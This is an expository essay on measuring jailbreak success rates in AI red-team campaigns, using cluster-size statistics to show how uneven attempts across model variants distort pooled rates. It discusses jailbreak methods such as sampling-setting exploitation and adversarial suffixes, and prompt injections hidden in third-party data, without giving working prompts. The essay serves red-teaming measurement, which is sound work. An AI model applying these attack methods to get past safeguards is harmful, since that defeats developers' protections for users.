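# Estimating jailbreak rates when red-teamers make more attempts on some model variants than on others

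## Red-team campaigns as clustered data

A red-team campaign is an organised attempt to make an AI model break its own rules, usually run by or for the developer to find faults before outsiders exploit them. The testers, who may be people, other AI models, or people working with software, write inputs intended to draw out behaviour that the developer has trained or configured the model to refuse. An input that gets past those safeguards is a jailbreak. Red-teaming began largely as a search for examples of failure, but developers and researchers now also use it to measure the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by a stated denominator such as attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that people routinely rely on such rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a mitigation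 has worked.

In many campaigns, testers attack several models but seldom divide their attempts evenly among them. To report a single jailbreak rate for the whole campaign, an analyst has to average over the models, and reasonable ways of averaging can give rates that differ several-fold. Since about 2001, biostatisticians have developed methods for a very similar problem in data on teeth, animal litters and hospital patients.

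### What a campaign records

The target of an attack is a model variant, meaning one model, version or configuration. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers in the United States attacked three variants: GPT-5-Mini, a hardened version of it, and the hardened version with a monitor checking its output. Each worker took on ten pairings of a variant with a type of task, refining the attack along the way. The success rate fell from 36.2% on the original model to 11.7% on the hardened one and 7.1% with the monitor added. On average, the workers made more attempts per task on the two hardened variants, where they succeeded less often.

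An attempt is one try at making a variant break its rules, logged as a success or a failure. A session is the series of attempts that one tester makes on one variant in pursuit of one goal. A success rate can use either as its denominator. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test suite for automated attacks, reports the percentage of test cases that elicit the unwanted behaviour from the target model. The target's responses are deterministic, so repeating a test case would add nothing. Human testers often try variations of the same attack, and the choice of denominator can then change the result greatly. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses data from a public platform of security challenges built on language models. In those data, 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on.

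A success rate depends on how the model was tested as well as on the model itself. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists four other factors that affect the rate: the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and with what means) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. The sampling protocol includes the number of attempts on each variant, which is easily left out of reports that give a single overall rate.

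### A running example

In a hypothetical campaign against four variants, A to D, $p_i$ is the true probability that an attempt on variant $i$ succeeds, $n_i$ is the number of attempts on it, and $x_i$ is the number of successes. Variant $i$'s observed rate is $x_i/n_i$.

| Variant | Successes $x_i$ | Attempts $n_i$ | Own success rate | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 40% | 3.2% |
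| B | 20 | 100 | 20% | 6.5% |
| C | 20 | 400 | 5% | 25.8% |
| D | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 64.5% |
| All | 80 | 1,550 | | 100% |

The pooled rate is all successes divided by all attempts, 80/1,550, or 5.2%. The equal-variant rate is the plain average of the four variants' rates, (40% + 20% + 5% + 2%)/4, or 16.75%, which is more than three times the pooled rate.

Neither is an arithmetic error. The pooled rate is the chance of success for an attempt drawn at random from the log. The equal-variant rate is the chance of success if one first draws a variant, with equal odds for each, and then draws one of its attempts. (Other weights are possible, such as each variant's share of real use.) Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, gives an identity that, applied to success rates, shows exactly where the gap comes from:

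pooled rate − equal-variant rate = Cov($n_i$, $x_i/n_i$) / mean of $n_i$

The covariance, taken over the four variants, measures whether heavily tested variants tend to have high or low success rates. In this campaign it is about −44.9. Dividing it by the mean number of attempts, 387.5, gives −11.6 percentage points, which is the whole difference between 5.2% and 16.75%. If the covariance were zero, the two rates would be equal, however unevenly the variants were tested. For example, if all four variants had failed on 5% of attempts, both averages would be 5%, even though D would still account for nearly two thirds of the log.

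The pooled rate therefore depends partly on how the testers divided their attempts among the variants. If they had made 1,000 attempts on A and 50 on D, instead of the reverse, the expected pooled rate would have been about 28% with the same underlying rates for each variant. The equal-variant rate would have stayed at 16.75%. One weakness of the equal-variant rate is that 10 of those 16.75 points come from variant A and are based on only 50 attempts.

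Each variant's own rate can be sound even when the overall rate is misleading. Testing D a thousand times does not affect the estimate for A, but a reader told that "jailbreaks succeeded 5.2% of the time" would have little reason to suspect that one of the four variants was jailbroken in two of every five attempts.

The table is also consistent with different testing plans. The testers may have known in advance that D was the hardened release and A an early prototype, and planned 1,000 attempts on D and 50 on A. Or they may have worked on each variant until they had twenty successes. The identical success counts suggest the second plan, but counts alone cannot establish which plan they used. Under either plan, the variants' true success rates differ. If every variant had a true rate of 5%, testers waiting for a twentieth success would need 400 attempts on average, with a standard deviation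 of about 87, so chance would be very unlikely to produce both 50 and 1,000. But stopping on a success biases each variant's estimated rate slightly upward, while a budget fixed in advance does not.

Uneven testing is common. On the platform studied in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, the hardest challenges often received the most attempts. One of them received 55,201 attempts, roughly a quarter of the total, and had a success rate of 0.03%, while the easiest challenge had a rate of 28.14%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which participants could switch freely between models and also spread their effort unevenly.

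### Teeth, patients and informative cluster size

Clustered data are observations that come in groups, called clusters. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the usual examples of patients within hospitals, pupils within schools and teeth within patients. Members of a cluster tend to resemble one another, so a hundred teeth from five mouths provide less information than a hundred teeth from a hundred mouths. Standard methods account for this resemblance, but they generally assume that a cluster's size is unrelated to the outcomes within it.

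Dental data violate this assumption. Gum disease causes tooth loss, so the patients with the worst gums have the fewest teeth left to measure. If one patient has 2 diseased teeth out of 28 and another has 3 out of 4, then 5 of the 32 teeth are diseased, about 16%, but the average of the two patients' rates is 41%. The healthier patient dominates the pooled rate because they have more teeth, just as variant D dominates the pooled jailbreak rate.

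Real data show the same pattern. Mitani (2019), in *Informative cluster size in observational studies*, reports a correlation of −0.47 between number of teeth and a score for attachment loss, a standard sign of gum disease, in 760 men from a long-running study of American veterans. The men had between 1 and 28 teeth each. Mitani also explains that the choice of average depends on its purpose. Someone costing dental treatment for a clinic needs to know how many teeth require work, and should count every tooth equally. A researcher asking which kinds of patient develop gum disease may prefer to describe the typical tooth of a typical patient, which means counting every patient equally.

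The formal condition goes back to Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001). Let $Y$ be the outcome for one member of a cluster, $X$ whatever explanatory variables the analyst has for it, and $N$ the size of the cluster. Cluster size is uninformative if

E($Y$ | $X$, $N$) = E($Y$ | $X$)

and informative if the two sides differ. In words: once the analyst knows $X$, does learning the size of the cluster change the expected outcome? Nevalainen, Datta and Oja (2014), in *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size*, extended the condition from the average of $Y$ to its whole distribution. For an outcome that can only be success or failure the extension changes little, because the average already fixes the distribution.

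Cluster size in the example campaign is about as informative as it could be. With $X$ empty, the expected success rate is 16.75% for an attempt drawn at random from a randomly chosen variant. If the analyst learns that the variant received 1,000 attempts, the expected rate falls to 2%. If the variant received 50, it rises to 40%.

Now let $X$ record which variant the attempt was on. If the testers fixed their budgets in advance, $N$ adds no information once $X$ is known. For example, knowing that an attempt was on D is enough to give an expected rate of 2%. The condition therefore holds given $X$, but the pooled and equal-variant rates are still 5.2% and 16.75%. *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* (2026) makes the general point that meeting the condition given $X$ does not make the overall averages agree, because cluster size may still be associated with $X$. The rate for each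 variant can therefore be sound even when the overall rate is not. Recording more about each variant does not solve this problem unless the analyst plans to report the variants separately and never average them.

Statisticians differ on what makes cluster size informative, and the difference matters more for red-teaming than for dentistry. As Seaman and colleagues explain, some call cluster size informative when it is related to the cluster's underlying tendency, which in a campaign is $p_i$. Others, including Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg, call it informative when it is related to the outcomes. If size is related to the tendency, it is also related to the outcomes, but it can be related to the outcomes without being related to the tendency. Suppose four variants all have a true rate of 5% and the testers stop at the twentieth success on each. The luckier the testers are on a variant, the fewer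 attempts they make and the higher the rate they record. The number of attempts is then related to the recorded outcomes even though every variant is equally vulnerable.

Nevalainen and colleagues distinguish three ways that cluster size can be related to outcomes. A hidden common cause may affect both, as when poor dental health leaves a patient with fewer teeth and more disease in those that remain. The outcomes may determine the size, as in a study that follows patients for a fixed time and counts the gaps between repeated illnesses, where people with short gaps contribute more of them. Or size may affect the outcomes, as when mouse fetuses in a small litter grow heavier because each has more room. A campaign planned around a known weakness resembles the dental case, with vulnerability as the common cause. In a campaign that stops at the twentieth success, the outcomes determine the number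 of attempts, as in the illness study.

### Earlier work on AI evaluation

Clustering is familiar to people who evaluate language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced standard errors that account for questions drawn in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. On one reading-comprehension test, the corrected standard error was about three times the naive one. The correction did not change the average score, which still weighted every question equally, because Miller was concerned with the precision of that average and not with whether large groups of questions might be easier or harder than small ones.

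Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, studied a setting closer to a red-team campaign. They estimate an average rating when some ratings are missing, and their clusters are users, some of whom ask many more questions than others. They too give each observation equal weight. Their basic model also assumes that every observation has the same distribution regardless of cluster size, which rules out informative cluster size. A later model in the paper drops that assumption, but they still estimate the average over all observations.

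The nearest precedent is an example in Noonan's paper, which is mainly about how clustering affects cutoffs estimated from a sample. The example uses a released dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, each with a score derived from a language model's chance of success. Questions had between 8 and 135 rows each, and those with more rows tended to have lower scores (rank correlation about −0.42). Noonan set a cutoff that about 89% of the rows fell below. Weighting questions equally, instead of rows, lowered the share below the cutoff from 0.891 to 0.841. Noonan treats this five-point drop as a change in the quantity being estimated, separate from sampling error, and the gap between 5.2% and 16.75% should be read the same way. However, the data don't involve attacks, and nobody was deciding after each row whether to continue.

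No published study appears to have applied informative cluster size to red-teaming, though the necessary ideas exist in separate fields. Critics of attack success rates, most notably Chouldechova and colleagues, have shown that such a rate is only an estimate of an underlying quantity and that studies often compare rates that estimate different quantities. Biostatisticians have defined informative cluster size, and their standard remedy is to weight each observation by one over the size of its cluster. Applied to a red-team campaign, this weighting gives exactly the equal-variant rate.

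The case for averaging the cluster averages was made with clusters like dental patients. Nevalainen and colleagues show that this method recovers the typical member's expected outcome when the order of observations within a cluster does not matter, and that the pooled mean in general does not. Order does matter in a campaign that stops on a success, because the last attempt on every variant is then always a success. Testers also choose how many attempts to make and can see the results as they go, whereas dentists do not choose how many teeth a patient has. And Mitani had 760 patients to average over, while a campaign may have four variants that a developer picked by hand. Whether the biostatistical remedies carry over to red-teaming depends first on which rate the analyst is trying to estimate, and then on how much each of these differences matters.

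## Choosing which jailbreak rate to estimate

Any overall jailbreak rate for a campaign is a weighted average of the variants' own rates. With $K$ variants and weights $w_i$ that add up to one, it has the form

overall rate = $w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_Kp_K$

The right weights depend on what the reader wants to know. A security team worried about one exposed prototype needs different weights from a product manager worried about the average customer, and more data will not make their answers match. In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity someone wants to estimate. An analyst who divides all successes by all attempts has also chosen an estimand, perhaps without noticing.

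### Four rates and who would want them

The table applies four sets of weights to the running example, treating each variant's observed rate as its true rate. The usage shares are hypothetical.

| Rate | Weights on A, B, C, D | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3.2%, 6.5%, 25.8%, 64.5% | 5.2% | How often did an attempt in this campaign succeed? |
| Equal-variant | 25% each | 16.75% | How vulnerable is the average variant on the list? |
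| Usage-weighted | 2%, 8%, 20%, 70% | 4.8% | How often would attacks succeed if attackers were spread across the variants as users are? |
| Weakest-variant | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 40% | How often would an attack succeed if the attacker could pick the target? |

The pooled rate is useful to someone interested in the attempts themselves. A manager planning to repeat the campaign with the same allocation could use it to predict how many successes the reviewers will have to read. A company logging real attacks on its products would also want it, because the log records what attackers did, whereas in a red-team campaign the testers decide how many attempts each variant receives.

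The equal-variant rate would interest a researcher who treats each variant as one product of a developer's safety training and asks how well that training usually works. However, the rate depends on what counts as a variant, a problem dental researchers rarely have because their patients are clearly distinct. If the developer added a near-copy of A to the list, also with a 40% rate, the equal-variant rate would rise to 21.4% even though no user faced a new risk.

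The usage-weighted rate is the natural starting point for estimating risk in deployment. It is close to the pooled rate here only because the testers happened to divide their attempts roughly as users divide their time. If half of D's users moved to B, the usage-weighted rate would rise from 4.8% to 11.1%, while the pooled rate would stay at 5.2%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to categories of harm, multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse in each category by how common that category is in real use.

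However, usage shares correct only the mix of variants. The attempts on each variant still come from people trying to break it, so 4.8% is not the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. Wording also affects the rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) rewrote harmful queries in 25 ways each and found that rewriting could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Attackers may also favour different variants from other users, so where a developer has data on attack traffic, shares of that traffic would make better weights.

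An attacker who can choose a variant and knows which is weakest will attack that one, so a team deciding whether to leave A online should look at the weakest variant's rate. Withdrawing A would halve that rate, from 40% to 20%, but would lower the pooled rate only from 5.2% to 4.0%. An attacker who doesn't know which variant is weakest and tries each one once would still have about a 55% chance of at least one success if the outcomes were independent. The weakest variant's rate is easy to overestimate, because the variant with the highest observed rate is often one on which the testers were lucky, and A's rate comes from only 50 attempts.

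An analyst can estimate any of the first three rates by weighting the attempts appropriately, but only for variants that somebody attacked. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, note that clusters with no observed members contribute to neither the average over members nor the average over clusters. Likewise, the pooled and equal-variant rates leave out any variant that nobody tested, and they don't show that it is missing. If that variant has users, the analyst has to guess its jailbreak rate to calculate the usage-weighted rate.

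### Why the pooled and equal-variant rates differ

Noonan's identity for the gap between these two rates takes only a few lines to derive. Write $\bar n$ for the mean number of attempts per variant and $\bar p$ for the equal-variant rate. The covariance of $n$ and $p$ over the $K$ variants is the mean of their products minus the product of their means:

Cov($n$, $p$) = $\frac{1}{K}\sum n_ip_i - \bar n\,\bar p$

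Now divide both sides by $\bar n$. Since $K\bar n$ is the total number of attempts, the first term on the right becomes $\sum n_ip_i / \sum n_i$, which is the pooled rate, and the second becomes $\bar p$. Hence

pooled rate − equal-variant rate = Cov($n$, $p$) / $\bar n$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the gap is also the product of three numbers: the correlation between the variants' attempt counts and their jailbreak rates, the standard deviation of the attempt counts divided by their mean, and the standard deviation of the rates. In the example these are −0.789, 0.976 and 15.06 percentage points, which multiply to −11.6 points. Making ten times as many attempts on every variant would not change the gap.

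Survey statisticians know the same result in another form. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives the error of a sample mean as the covariance between the outcome and inclusion in the sample, divided by the fraction of the population sampled. The paper is about very large nonrandom samples, where size alone does little to prevent this error. A log of 200,000 jailbreak attempts can have the same problem.

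The public prompt-injection competition is a real example with a different kind of cluster, the source model that each attack originally beat. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that the organisers collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on every model. Only 44 of these came from Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and they worked on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, was the source of 344. In general, attacks from robust models were scarcer and transferred better. The covariance between a source model's number of attacks and their success rate is therefore negative, so the published transfer rates, which count every attack equally, are probably lower than they would be if each source model counted equally.

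### When attempts are inversely proportional to vulnerability

In the running example, each variant's number of attempts is 20 divided by its success rate. More generally, suppose $n_i = c/p_i$ for some constant $c$, so that every variant yields $c$ successes on average. Then the pooled rate is

$\dfrac{Kc}{c/p_1 + \dots + c/p_K} = \dfrac{K}{1/p_1 + \dots + 1/p_K}$

which is the harmonic mean of the variants' rates. For A to D it is 4/(2.5 + 5 + 20 + 50), or 5.2%. Testers who work on each variant until they reach a fixed number of successes will produce roughly this pattern. So will planners who guess the rates well and want a similar number of successes from each variant.

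A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest rates. It can never be more than $K$ times the smallest one, so with D at 2% the pooled rate could not exceed 8%, however high the other three rates were. If A's rate doubled to 80%, testers would need only 25 attempts to reach twenty successes. The equal-variant rate would rise by ten points to 26.75%, but the pooled rate would still round to 5.2%. If the developer instead added a fifth variant with a rate of 0.1%, testers would need 20,000 attempts to get twenty successes on it. The pooled rate would fall from 5.2% to 0.46%, although the original four variants would be as vulnerable as before. The equal-variant rate would fall only from 16.75% to 13.4%.

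The harmonic mean does have one practical use, which is estimating how many attempts testers need. An attempt on A succeeds 40% of the time, so a success on A takes 2.5 attempts on average, while a success on D takes 50. Breaking all four variants once would take 77.5 attempts on average, or 19.4 per success, which is one divided by the pooled rate. That helps someone planning testers' time, but few readers will interpret a headline jailbreak rate that way.

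### How medical trials handled the choice

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment or a control condition. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, illustrate the problem with a fictional trial. The treatment effect is 5 in three clusters of 10 people each and 1 in three clusters of 100 each. The average effect is 1.4 if every participant counts equally (the participant-average effect) and 3 if every cluster does (the cluster-average effect). These correspond to the pooled and equal-variant rates, respectively.

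Which effect a trial should report depends on its aim. If a hospital programme aims to reduce deaths, Kahan and colleagues recommend the participant-average effect, because it measures the programme's impact on the patient population. If a programme aims to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, and each doctor's patients form a cluster, the cluster-average effect may also be of interest, because it describes the change in doctors' habits.

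Before this, statisticians often treated weighting as a way to gain precision. In *Estimands in cluster trials*, a commentary on the paper, Hemming and Taljaard (2022) argue that analysts should decide whether they want the effect for the average individual or the average cluster before considering efficiency. The running example shows why. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance is the most precise way to combine four estimates of a single common rate, but doing so with A to D gives 2.7%, which is lower than all four rates in the table and measures something different from each of them.

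The choice can also change a trial's conclusion. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a published trial under several estimands, varying two choices, one of which was weighting. The lowest odds ratio, 1.38, was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.17), but the highest, 1.83, was (p = 0.03).

The field has since agreed on what trialists must report. *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026) is based on a literature review, a three-round survey of 73 participants and a consensus meeting with 22 attendees. It keeps the five attributes that drug regulators already use to define an estimand, but amends three of them. One amendment is that trialists should state how they weight individuals and clusters. Trialists still choose the weighting themselves, and the framework's worked examples use the individual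 average for a trial of blood transfusion and the cluster average for a trial of hospital-room disinfection.

Red-teamers could adopt the reporting rule as it stands, but the participant average is harder to justify in red-teaming than in trials. A large hospital usually deserves more weight because its patients exist whether or not a trial enrols them. Kahan and colleagues mention an exception, where clusters that perform better also recruit better, so their size is partly an artefact of the trial. Red-teaming normally falls under this exception, because a variant has no natural number of attempts.

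Trialists also distinguish between treating their clusters as the whole population of interest and treating them as a sample from a larger one. For AI benchmarks, *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. A developer asking about four named releases can treat them as the whole population. Someone who wants to predict the rate for the developer's next release must treat those four as a sample, and so has only four data points.

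### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue most fully that red-teamers should define their estimand, the quantity they want to estimate. In their account, an attack success rate estimates a probability defined by a threat model, which has three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution of goals that attackers might pursue, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if the probabilities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and each rate estimates its probability well.

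Their main example is a published contest between two jailbreaking methods on the open model Llama 2 13B Chat. One method, called Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model samples its words, and scored 89%. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt, and scored 31%. But the first method drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, picked the most promising one and counted a success if that one was harmful. The second method had a single response per goal. If a response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

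$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$

so the same model on the same goal can score 1% or 98% depending on how many tries count as one. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how far repetition alone would go. They put 160 harmful prompts from another study to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, sampling each 50 times at a high level of randomness, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in that study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

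Unequal effort can have the same effect within a single campaign. Suppose an analyst counts a session as successful if any attempt in it succeeds, and testers give up after 3 attempts on variant A but after 100 on variant D. If each attempt has a constant, independent chance of success of 40% on A and 2% on D, 78% of sessions on A would succeed and 87% of sessions on D. D would look weaker even though each attempt on it is one-twentieth as likely to succeed. Comparing success within the same number of attempts avoids this problem, but that rate is harder to estimate because real testers learn and lose patience.

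The threat model in this account has a single target system. To average over several variants, an analyst has to add a fourth part, a distribution over targets. The weights in the average are this distribution. An outsider who can choose among public models poses a different threat from an employee who can reach only the version their company has installed, even if they have the same goals and skills.

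Weights cannot correct measurement errors, however. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true jailbreak rate of 50%, and an automated judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured rates are 60% and 46%.

### When variants faced different goals

So far we have given each variant a single rate, $p_i$, but that rate depends on what the testers were trying to make the variant do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Attacks aimed at breaching confidentiality succeeded 7.8% of the time when participants gave the instructions directly and 29.8% when they hid them in third-party data. Two equally vulnerable variants could therefore have success rates that differ by a factor of nearly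 four if testers mostly used direct instructions on one and hidden instructions on the other.

The usual remedy is to standardise, which means calculating what each variant's rate would have been if they had all faced the same mix of goals. If $p_{ig}$ is variant $i$'s success rate on goal type $g$, and $q_g$ is the share of that type in the chosen mix, then

standardised rate of variant $i$ = $\sum_g q_g\,p_{ig}$

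Suppose that the attempts on B and C in the running example divide as follows.

| Variant | Easy goals | Hard goals | All goals | Standardised to an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18/60 (30%) | 2/40 (5%) | 20/100 (20%) | 17.5% |
| C | 8/40 (20%) | 12/360 (3.3%) | 20/400 (5%) | 11.7% |

B's jailbreak rate is one and a half times C's on each type of goal, but four times C's overall. Most of the overall difference arises because testers pursued hard goals in 90% of their attempts on C. An analyst who wants an equal-variant or usage-weighted rate should standardise first and then average over the variants. Otherwise the result will mix differences between models with differences between goals.

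The mix $q_g$ is part of the estimand and needs its own justification. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point about comparisons between types of harm. If a test's designers wrote easy prompts about adult content and difficult ones about hate speech, a higher success rate on adult content may be due entirely to the prompts. The comparison becomes meaningful if each set of prompts reflects what people ask a deployed system.

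Changing the mix of goals does not always change the ranking of variants. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reports scores for 15 language models on a test covering 57 subjects, first weighting subjects equally, then weighting questions equally, and then giving science and mathematics double weight. The scores changed but the ranking did not. Two variants can swap places only if one is more vulnerable than the other on some goals and less vulnerable on others. In the example above, B is more vulnerable than C on both types of goal, so it will rank as more vulnerable under any mix applied to both variants.

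Standardisation also needs data on every type of goal in the mix. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) limits standardised scores to "supported cells", meaning combinations for which observations exist. Three of the 13 models in the prompt-injection competition could not process images, so participants attacked them on 29 goals instead of 37, leaving out those in which the agent operates a computer through screenshots. This affects comparisons between those three models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose overall rate of 8.5% was raised substantially by a 16.2% rate on the computer-use goals. GPT-5.1 also has empty cells, because it joined only for the second of the two main waves.

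Seaman and colleagues distinguish data that researchers could have collected but did not from data that cannot exist, such as the health of a lost tooth. GPT-5.1's missing results are of the first kind, and an analyst might reasonably estimate them. Results for a screenshot-based attack on a model that cannot see images are of the second kind, and a rate standardised to all 37 goals would describe a model with abilities that the real one lacks. A fair comparison of vulnerability would use the 29 goals that all the models can face. A buyer comparing total exposure may be better served by counting the impossible attacks as failed, since a model that cannot operate a computer cannot be hijacked while doing so.

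### Campaigns that only look for failures

Some red-teamers will object that their job is to find failures for developers to fix, not to measure anything, and that a working jailbreak is worth knowing about whether it took five attempts or five thousand. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their argument. Such a campaign doesn't need a rate, so its testers are right to look wherever they expect to find failures.

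Lists of failures can mislead readers, who tend to draw comparisons from them. In the running example, a failure-hunting team would report twenty jailbreaks for each of the four variants, and a reader could easily conclude that all four were equally vulnerable. If the next campaign found only ten on D, the model might be safer, or testers might have made half as many attempts. Claims about what testers did not find also depend on effort. In the prompt-injection competition, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 of the 37 goals. Those 13 successes show that the model can be broken on those goals, however many attempts participants made, but the other 24 goals count in its favour only because participants made about 12,000 attempts on it.

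Even teams that want only a list of failures should record every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, with its variant and goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that comparability problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless researchers have logged their experiments in fine detail. Existing logs were not enough for their own work, so they had to run new experiments.

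## Finding out why some variants received more attempts

The right correction for unequal effort depends on why the effort was unequal. In the running example, if red-teamers had fixed their budgets in advance, they would only need to choose how to weight the variants. Stopping at the twentieth success would also bias each variant's estimated rate. If variant D received a thousand attempts because it came first in a menu, the imbalance may be unrelated to vulnerability.

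### Three causes of unequal effort

In belief-driven allocation, testers set the number of attempts by what they knew or assumed about a variant before the recorded attempts began. A team may spend most of its time on the model it is about to release, or on one with a reputation for being hard to break. The imbalance is present from the first hour and stays roughly stable whatever the results are. The attempt counts are often round numbers because someone wrote them into a plan, and that plan, if it still exists, is better evidence of why the counts differ than anything in the log.

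In outcome-driven allocation, testers continue or stop because of the successes and failures they have already recorded. This can lead to more attempts on resistant variants or fewer. Testers who stop when they succeed spend longest on the resistant variants. But testers who have found a trick that works may keep using it where it works, and discouraged testers leave the resistant variants early. The evidence for this kind of allocation is in the order of the attempts, especially in how runs of attempts end.

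That order can settle a question that the success counts for A to D left open. Suppose the testers fixed their budgets in advance and did not improve with practice. The last attempt on a variant is then like any other, and the chance that it succeeded equals the variant's observed rate. The chance that the last attempts on all four variants succeeded is

0.40 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00008

or one in 12,500. If the testers worked until the twentieth success, four final successes are certain. An analyst who has the log in time order and finds all four can be fairly confident that the testers stopped on successes. Improvement with practice also makes late successes more common, but it raises the success rate of the attempts just before the last one too, and stopping on a success does not.

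Outside causes include a model being added late, an outage, the order of variants in a menu and the rules of a prize. With these causes, the log usually shows many testers starting or stopping attacks on a variant on the same day, regardless of their results. Prize rules are harder to classify, because the organiser sets them but they change how testers respond to results. If a rule pays only for the first success on each target, testers have a reason to stop there, and the analyst should treat the resulting pattern as outcome-driven.

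An outside cause of unequal attempts biases the average jailbreak rate unless it is unrelated to how vulnerable the variants are. Random menu order is unrelated to vulnerability on average. Late entry may be related, because variants added late are often newer models, and testers have already had weeks of practice when they first attack them.

### The Agent Red Teaming challenge of 2025

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, has published unusually complete figures for one of them. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, participants attacked 22 models on 44 target behaviours. The per-model counts in the results snapshot (Gray Swan, 2025) add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats. Newer models have since superseded all of the named ones, so the figures are useful here as evidence of how people divide their effort, not as a guide to current products. The table shows eight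 of the 22 models.

| Model, spring 2025 | Successes | Chats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,918 | 118,905 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| o3 (late entry) | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% |
| "Orion" (anonymous, late entry) | 1,640 | 35,350 | 4.64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,380 | 57,382 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large | 4,084 | 65,599 | 6.23% |
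| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

Participants made more attempts on the models that were harder to break. The correlation between chats and success rate is −0.47 over all 22 models, and −0.82 without o3 and Orion, which have few chats only because they joined towards the end. Including them hides much of the pattern, which is a good reason to identify outside causes, such as late entry, before testing for anything else.

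Beliefs about particular companies probably explain little of the difference in attempts, because participants saw code names and risked disqualification if they tried to identify the models. However, the snapshot gives a single code name for each model. If all participants saw the same code names, a model could still have gained a reputation during the month.

The prize rules are a more direct explanation. In Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, a participant's second break of the same behaviour on the same model earned no extra points on the main leaderboards, so anyone chasing points had a reason to move on after a success and keep trying after a failure. The first person to break all of a wave's behaviours on a given model also won a $300 bounty. This encouraged persistence too, since bounties on the most resistant models would have stayed open longest.

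The final standings fit this explanation. The top five participants all finished with 924 distinct breaks and were ranked by speed. Since 924 is 21 × 44, they had probably run out of combinations that counted.

Still, participants did not keep attacking each model until they reached a fixed number of successes. The three most resistant models received about 109,000 chats each and the three least resistant about 66,000 each, a ratio of 1.6. Equal numbers of successes from both groups would have required a ratio of 3.8. Many participants evidently gave up on the resistant models or never tried them for long. An analyst would need the order of the chats, not just the published totals, to tell whether participants stopped once they succeeded or consistently preferred resistant models.

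Even so, the choice of average hardly matters in this competition. The pooled rate is 3.46% and the equal-variant rate is 3.65%, a gap of 0.19 points. The correlation between attempts and success rate is strong, but the gap is that correlation multiplied by the variation in attempt counts (only about 29% around their mean) and in success rates (only 1.4 points). A competition with the same correlation but more uneven attempt counts could have a much larger gap.

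A separate problem is that o3 was added to the competition late. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the competition, warns that this may have inflated the observed success rate of attacks on it. Participants had by then spent weeks finding attacks that worked on other models, so the attempts on o3 included those attacks but not the weaker early ones. Reweighting the models doesn't correct this, because the distortion is in o3's own rate.

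### Two overall rates for one competition

The same paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, in a table that separates direct attacks (5.7%) from indirect ones hidden in third-party data (27.1%). The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gave 12.7% as the average success rate alongside the count of 62,000 successes, which is about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts.

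No weighting of the 22 models can reconcile the two figures, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component and no model in Gray Swan's table has a rate above 6.49% per chat. The figures must therefore have different denominators. The paper calls the figures in its table averages without giving a denominator. Elsewhere it defines its main success rate as successes divided by "user sessions", while Gray Swan divides by chats.

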